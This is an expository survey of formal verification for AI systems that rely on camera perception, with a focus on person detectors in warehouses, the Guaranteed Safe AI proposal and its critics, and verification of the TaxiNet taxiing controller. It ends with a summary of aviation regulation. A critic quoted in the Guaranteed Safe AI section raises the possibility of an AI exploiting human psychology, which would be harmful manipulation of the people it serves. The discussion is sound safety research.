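The reviewer needs a separate error rate for each combination of lighting and type of object, such as a packer who is standing, crouching, wearing dark overalls or half hidden by a shelf, because the average can be low even if the detector often fails in some conditions. Suppose that a detector misses people in about 1 in 1,000 test frames, and that 99% of the test frames come from well-lit aisles. It would have that average if it missed people in 1 in 2,000 frames in good light and 1 in 20 in dim light. In an hour with packers in a dim aisle, the robot would then miss them in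 about 1,800 frames, instead of the 36 calculated earlier. Each predicate also needs its own figures, as Gemma's uneven results with the drawer and the window showed.

Such a review needs a lot of images. If a detector makes no errors in n independent frames, an engineer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000 under one set of conditions therefore takes about 3,000 independent frames without a miss. Four kinds of lighting and five kinds of object make 20 combinations, which would require about 60,000 frames. A five-minute video at ten frames a second contains 3,000 frames, but they are not independent if they all show one packer in one aisle, and the video is then closer to one observation than to 3,000.

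The reviewer should also look at borderline frames. Some are close to a numerical threshold, for example when the detector's confidence is just below 0.3 or the estimated distance is 1.02 metres. In others, it is unclear whether a concept applies, as with a driver in a forklift cab, a reflection in a window or an arm reaching round a shelf. Packers are well placed to judge these unclear cases, and they don't need to know formal logic to do so. People cannot reliably tell 0.9 metres from 1.1 in a photograph, so the reviewer needs a separate measurement to check distances, such as one from a laser scanner.

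Frames near the threshold will not reveal every error. If the detector gives a crouching packer a confidence of 0.02, the frame is far from the threshold and the reviewer will never see it. The sample therefore has to include random frames, or frames in which another sensor detected something that the camera system missed. It would also be sensible for reviewers to label the images before they see the detector's answers. If people tend to approve whatever they are shown, as in the first experiment, a box already drawn around one packer may distract them from a second packer who has none. None of the experiments above tested this.

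Someone also has to review the formula and the grounding together, because the formula needs a margin for the detector's error, as in the braking rule. A logician who sees only the formula and a packer who sees only the pictures could each approve their part without noticing that the margin is missing.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend formal specifications well beyond warehouse robots and games. They argue that testing cannot provide enough assurance for the most dangerous AI systems, because testers may miss serious failures. Developers should instead supply a quantitative guarantee, which has three components:

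- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and which others can audit

The specification should encode the risks society is willing to accept, ideally decided through "collective deliberation". For turning the results into mathematics, Dalrymple and colleagues describe a scale from level 0, which has no specification, to level 7, where the specification covers everything people might want in every context. At level 3, people write formal rules for limited properties by hand. Level 4 combines a logical formula with neural networks that connect its concepts to the physical world, as most of the camera systems described above do. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of the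 specification and people audit every part.

Under the proposal, people do not have to understand the proof. They only have to trust the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long. But no program can confirm that a specification expresses what people want. At level 5, that task falls to human auditors, and the experiments give little reason to think that reading formulas would be enough. They do not rule it out, because most of the participants were amateurs who spent a few minutes on each case, whereas a professional team could spend months on one specification and use software to search for loopholes. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help by criticising proposed specifications and generating cases in which two candidates differ. NeuroSTAR already generates such cases, although a language model rather than a person judges them.

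Critics have mostly attacked the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay by Andrew Dickson, argues that the guarantees will apply only to simplified and uncertain representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, whose engineers had guarantees that its software would run as designed but not that the spacecraft would land safely on Mars. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a forum post that quotes Dickson at length, accepts that every guarantee is relative to a model but argues that the model can be cautious instead of exact. It might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. A monitor would switch to a more conservative backup if it detected departures from the model.

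Dickson also objects that advocates promise failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can itself include probabilities of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the real world for n steps with a probability of at least

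(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model includes the camera, missing a person counts as such an error. With ε at 1 in 1,000 and ten steps a second, the guaranteed probability falls to 55% after one minute and to 5% after five. The true probability may be much higher, since most misses do no harm, but the guarantee doesn't account for this. The formula also has no term for the possibility that the specification is wrong.

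In a forum discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic doubted that caution helps much, because a model that cannot tell safe computer code from code with a hidden vulnerability would have to forbid all code. The warehouse shield has the same problem if packers can appear anywhere at any moment. A defender answered that the model has to predict only the quantities in the specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate. The critic replied that almost anything can influence whether a person comes to harm, so predicting harm may be as hard as predicting everything else. How much of the world the model must cover therefore depends on the specification, and it must cover far less for "never send data outside this channel" than for "never harm anyone".

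Other critics doubt that anyone can write specifications of the second kind. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that people will specify and verify non-trivial safety properties "risible", but supports the idea of monitoring systems while they run. Another asks how to write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting human psychology.

The post also presents openness to democratic input as an advantage of the approach. This seems feasible for a rule about distance. A panel of packers could debate in ordinary language how close a robot may come, then watch the runs that a proposed formula only just permits. For a rule against psychological manipulation, someone would first have to decide what a manipulative run looks like, and people who are being manipulated may not recognise it.

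## Verifying a camera-guided aircraft on the runway

For taxiing aircraft, researchers have built small world models of the kind that Guaranteed Safe AI calls for, and these include the camera. The requirement is that the aircraft stays on the runway. If p is its distance from the centre line in metres and each edge is 10 metres away, the specification is

G |p| ≤ 10

This specification doesn't require anyone to define what counts as a person or as following too closely. But p is the aircraft's true position, and the controller receives only images.

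### Why a proof needs a model of the images

To prove this formula, an engineer has to show that no steering command will take the aircraft off the runway from any position it can reach. The command depends on the image, so the engineer has to know which images the camera can produce at each position.

The proof would fail if it had to cover every possible image. Even an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions. Nearly all are noise, and the controller may steer onto the grass in response to some of them.

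The proof requires a way to get from a fact, such as "3 metres left of the centre line", to every image the camera could take from that position, in any light and with any skid marks. The groundings described so far only go from an image to a fact, and the equations of motion don't provide the reverse mapping. Hunt and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming a fixed limit on the detector's error.

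Testing can find failures but can't prove there are none. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for conditions under which an experimental Boeing system strayed from the centre line or left the runway. They then retrained the system's neural network on what they found, which eliminated several kinds of failure.

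### TaxiNet

Much of this research uses TaxiNet, the neural network in Boeing's system. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. TaxiNet receives a camera image of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, the angle between its direction and the line. A controller turns these estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

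TaxiNet's developers trained it by supervised learning, in which every training image comes with the correct answer, rather than by trial and error. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) describes the same kind of training for a simulated version of the task.

Much of the verification also applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning, because a proof about a finished network does not depend on how it was trained. But while an engineer can compare TaxiNet's estimates with the true position, a policy that maps images directly to actions produces no estimates, so the engineer would have to record which actions it takes at each position instead. Any further training changes the network, so the engineer has to repeat the proof.

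### A generator in place of the camera

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies a smaller network for the same task. The network uses greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. These estimates steer a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 metres a second. The steering angle in degrees is −0.74 times the estimated distance in metres minus 0.44 times the estimated heading in degrees. An aircraft that is 5 metres off centre and pointing straight ahead should therefore steer back at 3.7 degrees, but if the network estimates the distance as 3 metres, it steers back at only 2.2 degrees.

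The proof has five steps:

1. The researchers collected 10,000 simulator images with known positions and headings. They used them to train a generator, a network that produces an image for any given position and heading. A second network tried to tell its images from the simulator's, and the generator learned to fool it.
2. The generator also takes two extra numbers, which account for differences between images taken at the same position, such as how much of a painted dash is visible.
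3. The researchers trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because verification software could not easily handle the original, and connected its output to the controller. The joined network has 4 inputs instead of 128 pixels.
4. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, software computed the smallest and largest steering commands that any position, heading and extra numbers could produce.
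5. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could reach next. The researchers marked the cells off the runway, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one, and so on.

An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell stays on the runway, whichever of the generator's images appears at each step. These cells cover every position on the runway if the heading error is fairly small. The marked cells on the runway are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outwards. The analysis is inconclusive for these cells because the calculated ranges are wider than the real ones.

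Katz and colleagues also proved a second property, that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees will be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there. This property allows the aircraft to leave the runway before it reaches the centre, which the first property forbids. For example, an aircraft that starts 10 centimetres from the edge and points almost 10 degrees outwards moves towards the edge at nearly 0.9 metres a second. Even with perfect readings, it needs most of a second to turn back, so it crosses the edge before returning to the centre.

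### Images the generator cannot produce

Both guarantees apply only to images the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues tested how well those images represent the simulator's by measuring the distance from each training image to the closest one the generator could make. The distances were mostly small, but the training images came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers left other weather and times of day to future work.

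They also narrowed the set of images after seeing their first verification results. The generator often produced faulty images when the extra numbers were close to −1 or 1, so they limited both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. The narrower range seems reasonable, because it hardly changed the distances to the training images. But whoever sets the generator's limits also decides which images the proof covers.

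The small pictures are another simplification. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that the original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes Katz and colleagues' joined network as a test case for verification software.

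*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) argues that the generator's extra numbers force the proof to cover far more images than necessary, because they have no physical meaning and an engineer has to give them wide limits. The paper's own model produces exactly one image per state, which makes verification easier but leaves out changes in lighting.

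*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but ties each extra number to a physical quantity such as lighting, so an engineer can state which conditions the proof covers. On the taxiing task, its model reproduced new images more accurately than Katz and colleagues' generator, with about the same number of parameters.

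They also verified a braking controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that must stop a car before it reaches a stationary obstacle. A separate network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera image. They used a generator that Cai and colleagues had built, and divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. Cai and colleagues had left 3,868 cells undecided.

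This result is complete, but it applies to a generator whose images of the road are poor. They scored 0.449 for structural similarity to the simulator's images, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues' own colour model scored 0.823, but verification with it left 18% of the cells undecided, and they replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify. They state that there is no formal guarantee that their model represents the camera it replaces.

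### An error table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu and colleagues replace both the camera and TaxiNet with a table of how often TaxiNet misreads each position, so they don't generate any images. They calculate the probability that the aircraft fails to stay within 8 metres of the taxiway's centre line, a requirement that comes from an industrial partner.

The researchers divided the taxiway into five bands and the headings into three groups, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from the partner. The table shows the results for position:

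| True position | Images | Read correctly | Misread as centre |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far left | 398 | 25% | 38% |
| Left | 2,693 | 37% | 63% |
| Centre | 4,084 | 84% | – |
| Right | 3,304 | 66% | 34% |
| Far right | 629 | 36% | 24% |

TaxiNet is least accurate on the far left and only slightly better on the far right. The researchers attribute its better accuracy at the centre to training data in which the aircraft mostly followed the centreline. Their full table includes eight images in which TaxiNet confused left with right, although they write that it never does. It also classified 211 of 1,972 rightward headings as leftward.

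A program called a probabilistic model checker combines these error rates with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft. At each step, it follows every possible reading to the resulting steering command and new position, and multiplies the probabilities along each path.

The probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway can be calculated by hand for the first few steps. An aircraft that starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, needs at least three bad steering decisions to leave. Based on the published figures, the probability that it leaves within the first three decisions is about 0.9%, and over 99% of that risk is of leaving on the right. An aircraft on the far right that is heading right has a 17% chance of leaving at the next decision, compared with 1.6% for an aircraft on the far left that is heading left. These figures describe a coarse model in which a single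 decision can move the aircraft by a whole band, so they are not estimates for Boeing's aircraft.

The calculation assumes that the labelled images represent those the aircraft will encounter, and that conditions do not change over time. Errors that never occurred in the data have zero probability in the model, although an error absent from 398 far-left images could plausibly have a true rate of up to about 0.75%. The researchers also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited data, but their software could handle only the first three decisions within two hours.

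### Two misreadings in a row

The model also treats misreadings at different steps as independent. Suppose two misreadings in a row put the aircraft off the runway, and each reading is wrong with probability 0.05. If they are independent, the probability that two particular consecutive readings are both wrong is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

But if the first misreading came from glare, the sun will probably still be in the camera's view at the next step. If a second misreading is 60% likely after a first, the probability is

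0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03

With glare, two consecutive errors are twelve times as likely as they would be if errors were independent, but the error table would be the same in both cases. Over 100 readings, the chance of at least one such pair is about 21% if the errors are independent. With glare it is about 72%, assuming that each reading depends only on the one before.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) provides evidence that TaxiNet's errors depend on lighting. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet read 964 bright images correctly and misread the heading in 44. Of the dark images, it read 499 correctly and misread the heading in 621. Darkness usually lasts for the whole taxi, so wrong readings tend to occur one after another.

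An engineer could use a separate table for each kind of lighting and let the model switch between them. This would require data on how long each condition lasts as well as how common it is. Katz and colleagues' proof doesn't need this data, because it assumes the worst image at every step. The proof covers glare, even in a hundred images in a row, but only if the generator can produce the effects of glare.

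### Random starting points and worst-case images

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines statistics for the aircraft's starting state with a worst-case proof for the images. The safety property is that the aircraft stays within a set distance of the centre line for K steps.

They draw 2,000 starting states at random. For each one, software computes every state that the aircraft could reach within K steps, given any image from a generator with ten extra numbers. If V of the N starting states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ the probability that a new start is safe is at least

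V/N − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

With N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.03. If 1,900 starts pass, the aircraft is safe from at least 92% of starts, with 95% confidence. Even if all 2,000 pass, the formula guarantees only 97%, and guaranteeing 99.9% would take more than 1.8 million starts. The bound is this loose partly because the formula has to work for any pass rate. When every start passes, the 3/n rule from the previous section gives about 99.85% from the same 2,000 starts.

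The proof assumes that every real image is within a distance ε of some image the generator can produce for the same state, so it must cover every image within ε of a generated one. To support the assumption, Ma and colleagues searched for the closest generated image to each image in a test set. They reported the average error, which fell as they gave the generator more extra numbers. But the assumption requires the error to be at most ε for every real image, and a low average on a test set does not show that.

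Ma and colleagues set the limit for the aircraft at 12.5 metres from the centre line but trained the generator on images taken within 10 metres of it. A run that passes the check may therefore include positions for which the generator had no training examples.

Ma and colleagues also use verification to train safer controllers. They start with a controller that already performs well, then train it to maintain that performance while keeping the computed range of reachable states small. During training, they use hard-to-verify starting states more often and gradually increase K. In the taxiing task and three others, the resulting controllers had higher guaranteed safety probabilities than those from three earlier methods.

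Another task was to fly a drone past an obstacle in a simulator, using a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers added the safety goal directly to that training. However, the safety properties they list for the drone are limits on altitude and tilt, so a drone could satisfy both and still hit the obstacle.

### Checking images while the aircraft taxis

The guarantees depend on which images appear, so it makes sense to check each image as it arrives. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a check based on the activity inside TaxiNet. They used software and a separate set of labelled images to find patterns of activity that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. When one of these patterns appears, the system discards the reading and takes another picture. After ten failures in a row, the system stops or switches to a safe mode.

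The check rejected 17.9% of the images. On the rest, TaxiNet's accuracy rose from 62% to 66% for the position band and from 70% to 76% for the heading group. With these error rates, the chance of leaving the taxiway in the first three decisions falls from about 0.9% to 0.4%. But the check still misses many errors, since TaxiNet classifies 32% of the accepted far-left images as centre.

The model also treats repeated pictures as independent, which gives ten rejections in a row a probability of about 1 in 30 million. If glare makes a rejection 90% likely to follow another, the probability is about 1 in 14. The aircraft would then stop often, which is safer than continuing but would make the system hard to use.

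Another possible check is whether the generator could have produced something close to the current image. This could catch snow or a dirty lens. However, the guarantee requires a match at the aircraft's true position, which the system does not know while running. An image taken 8 metres from the centre line might pass because it matches one the generator produces for 3 metres. A second source of position, such as satellite navigation, could help catch such errors.

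### What aviation regulators ask for

On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a proposal on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, including those built by supervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

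In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs its function safely within a "declared operational domain", the conditions its developer designed it for. The evidence includes defined requirements, verification and validation, robustness tests and performance monitoring. Developers must also control how they collect, select and label data, and how representative the data are.

These demands match the assumptions behind the three methods quite closely. Katz and colleagues' proof could cover an operational domain no wider than what the generator reproduces, which is a short stretch of one simulated runway. Păsăreanu and colleagues would have to show that their 11,108 images represent the airports and weather in which the aircraft will operate. Ma and colleagues would need evidence about the worst match between real and generated images, as well as the average match.

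The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) states in *Technical Discipline*, a page on its machine learning work, that assuring the safety of machine learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify them. Industry groups are working on a shared standard, and in August 2025 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE presented guidelines to the FAA for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning.

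*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about operating conditions into evidence about a neural network. If a developer declares that the aircraft will taxi only in daylight on a dry runway, someone still has to decide how low the sun may be, how many images to collect at each sun angle, and how long the glare may last.
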